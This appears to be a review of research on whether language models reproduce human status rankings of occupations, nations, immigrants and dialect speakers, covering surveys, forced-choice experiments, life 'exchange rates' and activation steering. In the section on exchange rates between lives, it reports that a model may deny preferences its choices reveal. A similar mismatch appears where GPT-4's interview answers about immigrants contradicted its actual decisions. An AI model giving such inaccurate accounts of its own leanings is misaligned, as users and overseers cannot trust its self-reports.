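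Gmyrek and colleagues listed the occupations on which GPT-4 and the public differed by more than half a standard deviation. For prestige, GPT-4 overrated 60 and underrated 50. These 110 are nearly a fifth of the occupations compared, which is about as many as a correlation of 0.92 should produce.

GPT-4 tended to overrate digital, sales and marketing occupations and to underrate illegal or stigmatised ones. It also underrated some occupations that are unusual in Britain, such as village head.

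| Occupation | British mean for prestige | GPT-4's mean for prestige |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiologist | 82.0 | 87.8 |
| Lifeguard | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 33.2 | 54.3 |
| Charity collector | 31.8 | 57.8 |
| Online scammer | 5.0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and the British differ on lifeguards by more than the 12-point gap suggests, because the British put them about 11 points above their average occupation and GPT-4 put them about 9 points below its own. The researchers requested a justification on the first run. GPT-4's response listed saving lives in lifeguards' favor and, against them, that the job needs no degree and often goes to young people for a season. Gmyrek and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives formal qualifications too much weight. On the same run, GPT-4 gave charity collectors 85 for social value, compared with a British average of 45. Its justification cited their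 altruism, but also mentioned that some people feel pressured by collectors in the street.

The later GPT-4o gave much the same kinds of reasons for its own ratings. As the lifeguard example shows, a model can list the right considerations and still weigh them differently from the public. The kind of standing a researcher asks about also matters, and the four scales used by de Vries and colleagues allow for this. Their success with several scales suggests that the British result did not depend on one particular prompt.

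GPT-4's success may come partly from repeating earlier survey results. Sociologists have published prestige scores for decades, and Gmyrek and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-4 drew on such studies. Its errors on new digital jobs, which the older scales do not list, fit this explanation, but they would also occur if people had written less about chatbot trainers than about judges. If GPT-4 did draw on the published scores, its success is weaker evidence that models absorb the hierarchy from everyday writing, though this hardly matters to a user who only wants the public's ranking.

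### Predicting an opinion and holding one

Gmyrek and colleagues asked GPT-4 what an average British resident would say. Someone who believes that janitors deserve as much respect as surgeons could still answer that question accurately. The 0.92 is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could predict public opinion, but not that it would rank occupations the same way itself. The researchers chose this wording because GPT-4 tended to reply that it had no personal opinions when asked for them.

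Even with a disclaimer of that kind, a model may still favour some occupations in what it writes and chooses. Rating tasks can't resolve the philosophical question of whether a language model can value anything as a person does, but researchers can test whether a model's behaviour follows the prestige order when nobody has asked it to give the public's view.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, come close to such a test. They gave people and eleven open models the same short descriptions of invented persons, varying several attributes at once to estimate the effect of each. The models answered in their own voice. In one task, respondents took the role of a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Germans rated waiters 0.27 points lower than civil engineers, while the eleven models rated them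 between roughly zero and 0.17 points lower. In another task, respondents judged whether a worker's wage was fair. Germans leaned towards calling doctors' wages too low. The largest post-trained models came closest to the human pattern, again with smaller effects.

These results suggest a weak version of the human ranking, but prestige is only one possible reason for it. A landlord has a financial motive to prefer an engineer to a waiter. The German respondents did not distinguish significantly between engineers and electricians, which seems to reflect concern about whether a tenant can pay the rent more than deference to status.

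Post-training did not consistently reduce the penalty for waiters, which shrank in three of the five pairs of models that allow the comparison and grew in two. By contrast, Weeber and colleagues found that post-trained models often favoured groups that people disadvantage, such as transgender applicants. They suspect, but did not test directly, that words such as "trans" trigger the approving answers that developers have rewarded. Developers may have given class less attention than race. On questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, the largest post-trained Qwen model scored 14.9 for stereotyped answers about socioeconomic status and 1.0 for those about race, where 0 means no leaning either way.

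In other tests, models' reactions to occupation match neither the public's nor each other's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people evaluated a person in a scenario involving a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The occupation did not significantly affect the answers of the 604 human participants. It accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 percent in GPT-4o's, and the occupation that drew the most condemnation differed between the two models. These percentages exaggerate the contrast with people if the models' answers vary little from run to run, as GPT-4's did, because even a small steady difference then accounts for most of the variation. The difference between the models in which occupation they condemned most is harder to explain this way, and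 it would be unexpected if both had adopted the public's ranking.

Models' choices of work may also show how they value occupations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports tests in which newer models chose between tasks from real occupations. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players from their wins and losses. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services scored above zero, those from finance, retail and real estate scored below it, and those from health care scored close to it. A model that simply preferred prestigious work should have chosen medical tasks more often. The models also agreed only moderately. Correlations between their rankings of sectors were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, with a few near zero or slightly negative. Wanting to do a task is also different from respecting the people who do it; many people, for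 example, admire surgeons but would not want to operate.

The human ranking shows more clearly in the associations models make when prestige isn't mentioned. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* uses American prestige ratings to score the jobs that models match with a speaker's dialect. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* measures whether GPT-4o associates each of 65 occupations more with benefiting from AI or with being replaced by it. More prestigious occupations tended to be more strongly associated with benefiting, with a correlation of 0.71. Physicians and professors were at that end of the scale, and cleaners and drivers were at the other. GPT-4o may have been responding to education rather than prestige, since most of the favoured occupations need a degree, or to what people commonly write about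 automation.

Models also put too many professionals in their fiction. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared the occupations of characters that models invented with estimates of the world's workforce. The characters included far too many software engineers, product managers and teachers, and far too few farm labourers and machine operators. The researchers attribute this to the training text, in which high-status jobs come up more often. Kmetty and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance in their web archive, where the most frequently mentioned occupations tended to be the more prestigious ones. A model could reproduce this imbalance just by copying how often writers mention each job, without having learned to rate some jobs above others.

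### Whose ranking a model reproduces

By itself, GPT-4's closer fit with white respondents over 25 is weak evidence of a slant. About 77 percent of the survey's respondents were white, so a perfect prediction of the average would also have matched white respondents best.

Asking for one group's opinion is a better test. Gmyrek and colleagues rewrote the prompt to ask for the ratings of non-white men aged 55 and over, the group GPT-4 had matched worst. The share of variation in the group's ratings that GPT-4's ratings explained rose by only 0.01. GPT-4's justifications always mentioned the group's characteristics but gave no credible reason why its members might see occupations differently.

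The survey may account for some of this failure. If the prestige raters had the same ethnic mix as the whole sample, about 280 of them were non-white, and the researchers divided these into six groups by age and sex. An average of a few dozen people's ratings contains a lot of chance variation, which no model could predict. The same problem affects a comparison between white women and non-white men aged 55 and over. The men gave lower ratings to 19 of the women's top 20 occupations and higher ratings to all of the women's bottom 20. Part of this pattern would appear even if the two groups held the same views, because occupations that get extreme ratings from one group usually get milder ratings from another. Some real difference still seems likely, since earlier work by two of the researchers found that ethnic minority status predicted people's ratings better than age or gender did.

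The survey company balanced the sample by age, sex and ethnicity but not by education, and more than half of the respondents had a degree. Gmyrek and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with graduates and non-graduates separately. In American surveys, educated white people agree most closely with one another about the order of occupations, so a high correlation with this sample could partly reflect agreement with its graduates.

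Studies of other opinions suggest that models often have trouble reproducing the views of particular groups. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two open models play respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models' answers reflected assumptions about a country more than the attitudes of individuals in it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put moral and civic questions to a multilingual model in several languages and compared its answers with national surveys. The answers varied with the language, but they still matched Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries best.

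Neither study concerns occupations, and countries agree more on how to rank occupations than they do on morals. If Treiman was right that complex societies rank occupations in much the same order, a model with a largely Western ranking might do well elsewhere too. No published study appears to have repeated the British comparison in another country, or with one of the much more capable models released since GPT-4. Gmyrek and colleagues, whose journal article was published in 2025, asked for replications in other countries and with other models.

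The closest study is *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, in which three models rated the interests and personality traits that suit each of the 1,636 occupations in China's official classification, and a fourth settled disagreements. The interest ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with O\*NET, an American database built from more than two decades of surveys and expert ratings. But the study did not measure prestige, and agreement with an American database cannot show that a model's ratings match Chinese people's views. Testing that would require a survey of Chinese raters, with enough people from both cities and the countryside to see whether the two groups rank occupations differently and which group the model matches.

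## Do models rank nations, and by what order?

Language models rank nations, but the order depends on the task and the model. When large models share out something scarce among countries, they tend to put poor countries first. Two small models put richer, mostly Western countries first on the same task. When models are asked which country has the cooler people or the more interesting culture, the order changes with the kind of text they are writing. Nations have no accepted prestige scale, so researchers have compared models' rankings with national income, voting records or people's choices.

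### Which country has better vibes?

Kerche and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions comparing pairs of countries, cities or neighbourhoods. Its answers favoured the Global North (roughly, the richer industrialised countries) over the Global South (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The researchers called this the "silicon gaze" and considered it a built-in feature of generative AI. When they swapped the order of the two places in a question, the model gave the same answer 97 percent of the time.

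In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a ranking holds when the setting changes. They asked five models to compare every pair of 15 countries, seven from the North and eight from the South, on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. Each model answered the bare question, and also answered it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, where it reasoned briefly before choosing a country.

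The setting often changed the ranking. Trhlik and colleagues compared settings two at a time for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons. As a control, they tried two smaller changes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for which the figure was also 37 percent. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 10 percent of cases, and changing the parameter that controls randomness did so in 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce.

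On matters of taste, the gap between the average positions of Northern and Southern countries varied by 1.9 places between settings in a ranking of 15, compared with 0.4 places on democracy and life expectancy. Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the South on matters of taste. All five models shifted towards the South when writing a video blog script and towards the North when answering the bare question. Kerche and colleagues used bare questions, which may have made the Northern preference look stronger than it would in other uses, although Trhlik and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o-mini.

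None of the six traits is quite the same as status, since life expectancy is a matter of fact and good vibes are closer to liking than to respect. The experiment shows that a model's expressed liking for countries depends heavily on framing, but it does not show whether presumed competence does too.

### Reputation at the Security Council

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) used 722 United Nations Security Council records to test how four models portray the council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

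Choi and colleagues judge whether a model is biased about a country by comparing its description with the world as it is, rather than as it should be, because governments behave differently and an analyst need not treat them as identical. Their benchmark therefore needs a reference for how each country has behaved.

| What the model does | Reference for an unbiased answer | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
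| Picks the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two members | A ranking computed from votes | All four models placed China too close to the uncooperative end on six of eight Council functions, and the UK too far from it on six or seven |
| Ranks the five members by contribution, or as worst actor, on a topic | A ranking computed from votes | China fell below its reference place in 27 of 28 cases, and the US rose above its own in 27 |
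| Votes on a failed draft resolution as one country's representative | That country's real vote | All four models made France, the UK and the US too supportive; results for China and Russia varied |
| Names the member that supposedly vetoed a resolution that in fact passed | No member voted against it | Three models named Russia most often; GPT-4o-mini named the US most often |
| Writes neutral headlines about a failed draft | Equal resemblance to supportive and hostile headlines | Slightly hostile to Russia and slightly supportive of France in every model |

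Choi and colleagues conclude that models lean against China and Russia and towards the three Western members. How far this is an error depends on the references, and the one behind the first two tests is questionable. It gives a vote in favour 0.5 points, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1. It then multiplies votes in favour by 1 − s and votes against by s, where s is the share of resolutions in that area that the country helped to draft. The purpose is to discount support for a country's own proposals. But suppose two countries each cast one vote in favour and one against:

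- A country that helped to draft 10 percent of resolutions scores 0.5 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.35.
- A country that helped to draft 60 percent scores 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.4.

The same votes make the less active country look much more cooperative. This reference ranks China first on six of seven topics, including human rights. A model that ranks China lower on human rights therefore counts as biased, regardless of what its training data included about human rights outside the Council.

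The veto test has a different weakness. The model must name a member, and a sensible guess is the one that opposes resolutions most often. Choi and colleagues' reference puts Russia last on nine of its fifteen functions and topics, so a model could name Russia often just because it has learned the record.

The voting test is the most convincing because it compares simulated votes with real ones. An error of 1 means the model voted in favour where the country had voted against. Averaged over the 66 failed drafts, the error for the United States was between 0.24 and 0.37, depending on the model. Part of this error comes from a general tendency to predict support, since the models also overestimated support from most of ten elected members. For Japan, the average error was between 0.09 and 0.23. The sharp split between Western members and their rivals did not appear among the elected members,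 but they cast so few votes against that the test could hardly have detected hostility towards them.

If the pattern is real, it looks more like the view of world politics in Western newspapers than a ranking by power, which would put China above France.

### Who gets the article

A model's ranking of nations affects people more directly when the model decides whether to grant their requests. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a university professor who receives emailed requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In an earlier experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, real researchers were less likely to send articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. A fictional Pakistani doctoral student also got more replies to requests for data when writing from New York University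 than from a university in Lahore.

In a pilot, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model one request at a time, from a Northern or a Southern country. Every model granted every request, so the pilot showed no preference. They then switched to a forced choice, in which two people made the same request and the professor could share with only one of them.

The experiment paired each of 32 Northern countries with each of 80 Southern ones, for 2,560 pairs. Both people in a pair had the same academic rank. Each pair appeared in both orders, for three resources and four ranks, and the full experiment had 307,200 prompts. The published country list it used counts Qatar, Singapore and several members of the European Union as Southern, which made it possible to separate the effect of region from the effect of income.

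The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the Southern requester. The first two columns are medians across the combinations of resource and rank, and the third is the mean over both orders. The last column is an estimate for two countries with equal income per head.

| Model | North listed first | South listed first | Both orders | Equal income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 60 |
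| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 51.9 | 30.2 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 11 |

The three large models favoured the South and the two small ones favoured the North.

#### The effect of order

Every model chose a person more often when that person was listed first. Listing the Southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing the South by 4.5 on average. The effect was largest for Llama, which chose the South about 5 percent of the time when the South came second and 55 percent when it came first. A test that always listed the North first would therefore have shown Llama preferring the North almost every time, even though it had almost no preference for the North when the South came first.

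Position explains only part of the preference for the North. Llama chose the North about 95 percent of the time when the North came first. If it had only favoured whichever came first, it would have chosen the South about as often when the South came first, but it didn't. Averaged over both orders, both small models still favoured the North.

Claude declined to choose in 3.3 percent of prompts, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It declined more often when the Northern requester was listed first (5.7 percent) than when the Southern requester was (1.0 percent), and most often when the request was for a dataset. Counting these refusals as choices against the South lowers Claude's average rate of choosing the Southern requester only from 80.5 to 78.2 percent. The other models almost never refused.

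#### Poverty or region

The large models' preferences mostly followed national income, favoring requesters from poorer countries. When one Southern country was ten times as rich per head as another, the odds that a large model would choose its requester were about a tenth as high. Requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won all or nearly all of their comparisons. Those from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which also counted as Southern, did much worse. Gemini chose the American requester in 5 percent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 8 percent.

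At equal income, Claude had no detectable regional preference, Gemini slightly favoured the South and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. In the 6.3 percent of pairs where the Southern country was richer, such as Qatar against Greece, the large models chose the South only 38 to 44 percent of the time. Singapore was an exception for GPT-4o, which usually chose it despite its wealth.

Income had little effect on the small models. Gemma chose Dutch, Swedish and British requesters in 99 percent of their comparisons, but chose the one from Monaco, which is extremely rich, in only 30 percent. When the small models explained choosing a Northern country, they tended to cite its strong academic tradition and research networks. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced the choice, but a ranking with the Netherlands at the top and Monaco near the bottom resembles one by academic reputation.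 This is the result on nations that comes closest to a human status order. It also agrees in direction with the real researchers' replies, though Ibrahim and colleagues measured replies to single emails instead of choices between two people.

Some of Gemma's ranking apparently comes from a mix-up between the country of Georgia and the American state. Georgia was one of only two Southern countries that Gemma chose more often than not, and its explanations often cited how close the requester was to the university.

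AlDahoul and colleagues cannot determine why the small models' results differ from those of the large ones. They tested only five models, and the two groups differ in post-training and training data as well as size.

#### Rank within a country

In a second experiment, four people from the same country asked for the same thing: an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so about 95 percent of the time, even though the professor had the highest academic status. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets but chose the professor in 73 percent of requests for the CV. Gemma's choices for articles and datasets changed with the order of the options, and in one ordering it picked option B every time.

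The prompt's wording may have helped the PhD candidates. It said that they were "conducting dissertation research" but gave no purpose for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor, and the models cited the dissertation in 89 percent of their explanations for choosing a PhD candidate. The prompt also gave a purpose for the undergraduates, but the models rarely chose them, so a stated purpose was not enough by itself. The undergraduates were first on the list in 353 of the 355 cases in which the models chose them.

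Claude explained its choice in similar terms of need and access when it chose the poorer country or the PhD candidate, and in terms of reputation and responsibility when it chose the richer country or the professor. This suggests the large models treated the article as a form of help. Their preference for the South was also strongest for articles and weakest for the CV. When two tenured professors asked for the CV, GPT-4o and Claude each split their choices almost evenly.

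AlDahoul and colleagues call the large models' preference a bias because it depends on the requester's group, but accept that it can be a defensible way to break a tie. The prompt included instructions to analyse both people and avoid an arbitrary decision, but the two differed only in nationality, so the models had little else to base a choice on. Nobody has yet tested whether nationality would still matter if the emails also explained why each person wanted the data.

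### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. They did not ask for this number directly. They derived it in four steps:

1. The model repeatedly chose which of two outcomes it would prefer, where an outcome might be a certain number of lives in a certain country. Each pair appeared in both orders.
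2. The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. They treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ converts a standard score into a probability.
3. For each country, they fitted a curve that relates utility to the number of lives N: U(N) = a ln(N) + b. The logarithm means that each extra life adds less than the one before.
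4. They found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. The ratio of these numbers is the exchange rate.

For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. A forum post, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, gives a longer order that runs, from highest to lowest, Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with a Nigerian life worth roughly twenty American ones. This is almost exactly the reverse of a ranking by income per head. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may output a denial of any such preference when asked directly, similar to how the models in the gatekeeping pilot treated everyone alike until they had to choose.

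#### How much the rates can bear

The ratios sound more extreme than the choices behind them may be. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A flat slope, which means that the model pays little attention to the number of lives, therefore turns a small preference into a large ratio. Take two invented cases in which every utility has a variance of 1 and the exchange rate is ten to one:

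| Slope a | Difference in b | How often the model prefers one country's lives when the numbers are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.30 | 95 percent |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 66 percent |

The second model has a modest preference and is bad at counting. The ratio alone doesn't distinguish it from the first model, but a headline about trading ten Americans for one Japanese person describes the first much better.

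Interpreting choices that depend on the order of the options also requires an assumption. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked option A whether that was the car or the money. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model is indifferent when it always picks A, so they average over both orders and count such cases as an even split. Utilities fitted this way predict the model's other choices better, which supports the inference. Under the same interpretation, Llama in the gatekeeping experiment was indifferent in about half of its comparisons and preferred the North in most of the rest.

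Mazeika and colleagues checked that utilities stayed similar when they translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or placed the questions among software logs. These checks measured agreement over a whole list of outcomes, so a model that always chooses saving a child over getting a kayak can score well even if its ranking of countries shifts.

Trhlik and colleagues found this pattern when they ran a similar test in their five writing settings. Across 50 outcomes of all kinds, the rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96. For outcomes about saving lives in seven world regions, the two settings that disagreed most had a correlation of only 0.71 on average, and 0.42 for Qwen. The researchers also recalculated exchange rates in each setting, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

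That figure does not overturn the GPT-4o result, because Trhlik and colleagues tested other models and compared regions instead of countries. They also defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues solved for numbers of lives, so the 2.47 cannot be applied directly to the ten-to-one figure. But the new tests do undermine the idea that a model assigns one fixed value to a life in each place.

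There is less evidence on whether newer models rank countries in the same order as GPT-4o. The forum post summarises a later analysis that applied a similar method to newer models, but compared races and sexes instead of countries. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast had roughly equal rates across groups. This suggests that unequal rates are not unique to GPT-4o, but it does not show that newer models share its ranking of countries.

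#### Need is different from respect

The large models' gatekeeping choices and GPT-4o's exchange rates both favour people from poor countries, contrary to the usual order of nations. A model can favour these people because it associates their countries with need, and still expect less of their engineers, so the results don't establish that the models hold poor countries in higher esteem.

The reversal is evidence that the models have learned the ordinary ranking by wealth, since they could not favour poor countries so reliably without encoding which countries are poor. Post-training may have taught them to favour the disadvantaged, though neither experiment compared a model before and after post-training. People also often think that lives and journal articles should go to whoever needs them most, whereas decisions about jobs and visas usually depend partly on what the applicant can do.

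### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat an experiment by the political scientists Hainmueller and Hopkins, in which people chose which of two fictional immigrants the United States should admit. The profiles varied at random in nine attributes, including country of origin, education, profession, English skills, job plans and reason for applying. Each model made 10,000 choices, and Mao and Zhao estimated the separate effect of each attribute.

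The table shows their estimates for some of the countries as odds ratios. A figure of 1.2 means that an applicant from that country has 1.2 times the odds of admission of an otherwise identical applicant from India.

| Country of origin | Human participants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Poland | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| France | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
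| Mexico | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Somalia | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Sudan | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| Iraq | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1.43 |

GPT-3.5 roughly followed the human order at the top, clearly preferring applicants from the three European countries, but it showed no statistically significant penalty for those from Somalia, Sudan or Iraq. GPT-4 reversed the bottom of the human order and was most willing to admit Iraqis, whom people were least willing to admit. It may have associated Iraq and Sudan with danger and therefore with a stronger claim to refuge, although the profiles listed each applicant's reason for applying separately.

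Mao and Zhao report that nationality was not a major factor, which is right for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also report that most country effects were not significant, but this holds only for GPT-3.5, since five of GPT-4's nine country effects were significant at the 5 percent level. For GPT-4, having a contract with an American employer, rather than having to look for work on arrival, had about twelve times the effect of the largest country difference. For human participants, coming from Iraq instead of India hurt an applicant about as much as the contract helped. Comparing attributes within each decision-maker is safer here than comparing raw effects between them, because a decision-maker that answers more consistently shows larger effects for every attribute.

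Mao and Zhao also asked both models how they would judge applicants from each country, and the answers gave a much more familiar ranking. The models rated Germany and France highly for their stable economies and good education, and rated Poland lower for its weaker economy. They suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks". But in its actual choices GPT-4 favoured Poles about as much as Germans, and Iraqis slightly more than either, so its interview answers wrongly suggested a penalty for Iraqis.

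## Does a learned ranking change what a model decides?

GPT-4's answers about Iraqi immigrants predicted its choices poorly, so researchers need a more direct test of whether a ranking affects decisions. Some change the numbers inside a model that seem to represent an estimate of competence and check whether its decisions change. Others vary a sign of status in the text the model receives, such as a person's dialect, occupation or seniority. These tests find effects, but many are small or have a simpler explanation than a learned ranking. The main exception is that recent models give much worse ratings to people who write in a low-prestige dialect.

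### An internal score for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller measured how expert a user seems to a model. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Using activations from one of the middle layers, they subtracted the average for novices' statements from the average for experts' statements to get the expertise vector, e. They then scored each new prompt by how far the activations at its end, h, extend in the direction of e.

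The score is a scalar projection:

E = (h · e) / ‖e‖

Here h · e is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖e‖ is the length of e. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but if they had only two and e were (3, 4), its length would be 5. A prompt with activations of (10, 5) would then score (10 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 10, and one with activations of (13, 5) would score 11.8.

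The score passed some basic checks. Fuentes and Mueller used 100 questions from each of 20 professions and added a clause about the user. In nearly every profession, the score was higher when the user claimed a relevant job than an unrelated one. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in two of the three models.

A score can vary with expertise and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, they added a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model was working:

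h<sub>new</sub> = h + αe

This method, called steering, pushes the model towards the expert end of the direction when α is positive and towards the novice end when α is negative. In answers to professional questions, the model used longer sentences and harder words when steered towards the expert end, and wrote simpler text when steered towards the novice end.

### Steering a hiring decision

The same vector also changed hiring decisions. The models were given 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and answered yes or no to hiring each applicant. The table gives the percentage of applicants each model accepted.

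| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Gemma-2-2B behaved as expected of a model that chooses applicants by perceived expertise. Gemma-2-9B responded only to the downward push, and Llama-3-8B already accepted nearly everyone.

These are large interventions. Adding αe raises the score by α times the length of e, which is the average gap between the expert and novice statements. The upward push used an α of 5, so it raised the score by five times that gap. The applicants' own scores were close together. In Gemma-2-2B, accepted applicants averaged 35.07 and rejected applicants averaged 34.84. Steering therefore shows that a large push along this direction can change a decision, but not that ordinary differences between applicants do.

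Steering Llama-3-8B toward lower expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half. Without steering, however, the applicants it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that the model relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. They built vectors for several such qualities and found that most pointed in similar directions, so the expertise vector may partly represent a general impression of a good candidate.

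They also built a vector for hiring from pairs of résumés that did and did not suit the advertised job. Steering Llama-3-8B against this vector cut the hiring rate from 95.3 to 2.7 percent. But they chose the layer and position where the vector most favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 of the IT prompts, so they partly selected it for its effect on hiring. Finding a vector for suitability is also less worrying than finding one for status, because employers are supposed to consider whether applicants can do the job.

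### Gaps inside the model and gaps in its answers

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's output underestimate its bias, because internal scores varied between demographic groups more than the reading level of the answers did. Their evidence on race and gender is hard to interpret. In the text they describe the internal score as responsive to both, but in the caption to the figure of these scores they report no significant differences by race or gender. They also say in the main text that internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task, but in an appendix they report no significant differences.

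Where groups did seem to differ, their order often did not match the usual social hierarchy. Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to users who called themselves White or Black than to those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and much lower scores to White men. A model that had just learned the American status hierarchy should have done roughly the reverse. The low scores for White users were a feature of the post-trained version of Gemma-2-9B, so post-training may have produced them.

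The result on income is better supported because it also appeared in the models' answers. All three models wrote simpler answers for users who reported a low income than for those who reported a high one. The gap emerged with post-training and generally shrank when users also named a relevant occupation. Simpler language might help some low-income users, but a low-income electrician asking about wiring needs the same technical detail as a high-income one.

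In the hiring task, none of the models treated the four groups of names very differently. Gemma-2-2B accepted between 52 and 56 of the 111 applicants in each group, Gemma-2-9B between 85 and 89, and Llama-3-8B 105 or 106. These results rule out a large gap but not one of a few percentage points. If the applicants were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 13 points at a hiring rate near 50 percent. Reusing the same résumés across groups makes the comparison more sensitive than that. Bias can also appear when a prompt contains more realistic detail.

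### Dialect and the prestige of jobs

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether models match people with jobs according to how they write. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and judge each speaker's character. Their prompts never mentioned race but contained tweets in African American English or standard American English, some with the same meaning ("I be so happy" and "I am so happy"). They measured the probability the models assigned to various occupations for the writer.

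Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, repeated the test on newer models and give the formula for tweets with matching meanings. For an occupation t and n pairs of tweets, the association score is:

q(t) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English) ]

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average, and a negative score means the occupation is more probable after text in standard English.

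Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The occupations that the models linked most strongly with standard English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those they linked most strongly with African American English included cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment. The more strongly the models linked an occupation with African American English, the lower its prestige tended to be in American surveys. The association accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.44.

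The shifts in probability were small. The average score across occupations was −0.046, which, if the logarithm is natural, means that a typical job was about 4.5 percent less probable after a tweet in African American English. A shift of that size would seldom change which job a model ranks first, so the experiment is better evidence of a learned association than of biased job assignments. The researchers came closer to testing a decision in their hypothetical criminal trials, where the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models' output favored conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English.

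Post-training changed how models described African Americans much more than it changed their associations with the dialect. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, used far more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 when a prompt named African Americans, but its associations with the dialect were about as unfavourable as GPT-3's. Barnhart and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on human preferences. The models' covert associations changed little, whichever training method or data the researchers used.

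Nearly all of the models Hofmann and colleagues tested also very strongly linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects differed in content. This comparison mixes dialect with topic, since a tweet about a night out may suggest a different job from one about a conference, whatever the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues defend using unmatched tweets on the grounds that real applicants don't post the same messages in different dialects. That is a good reason to expect unequal outcomes in practice, but only the tweets matched for content can show that dialect causes them.

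#### Newer models

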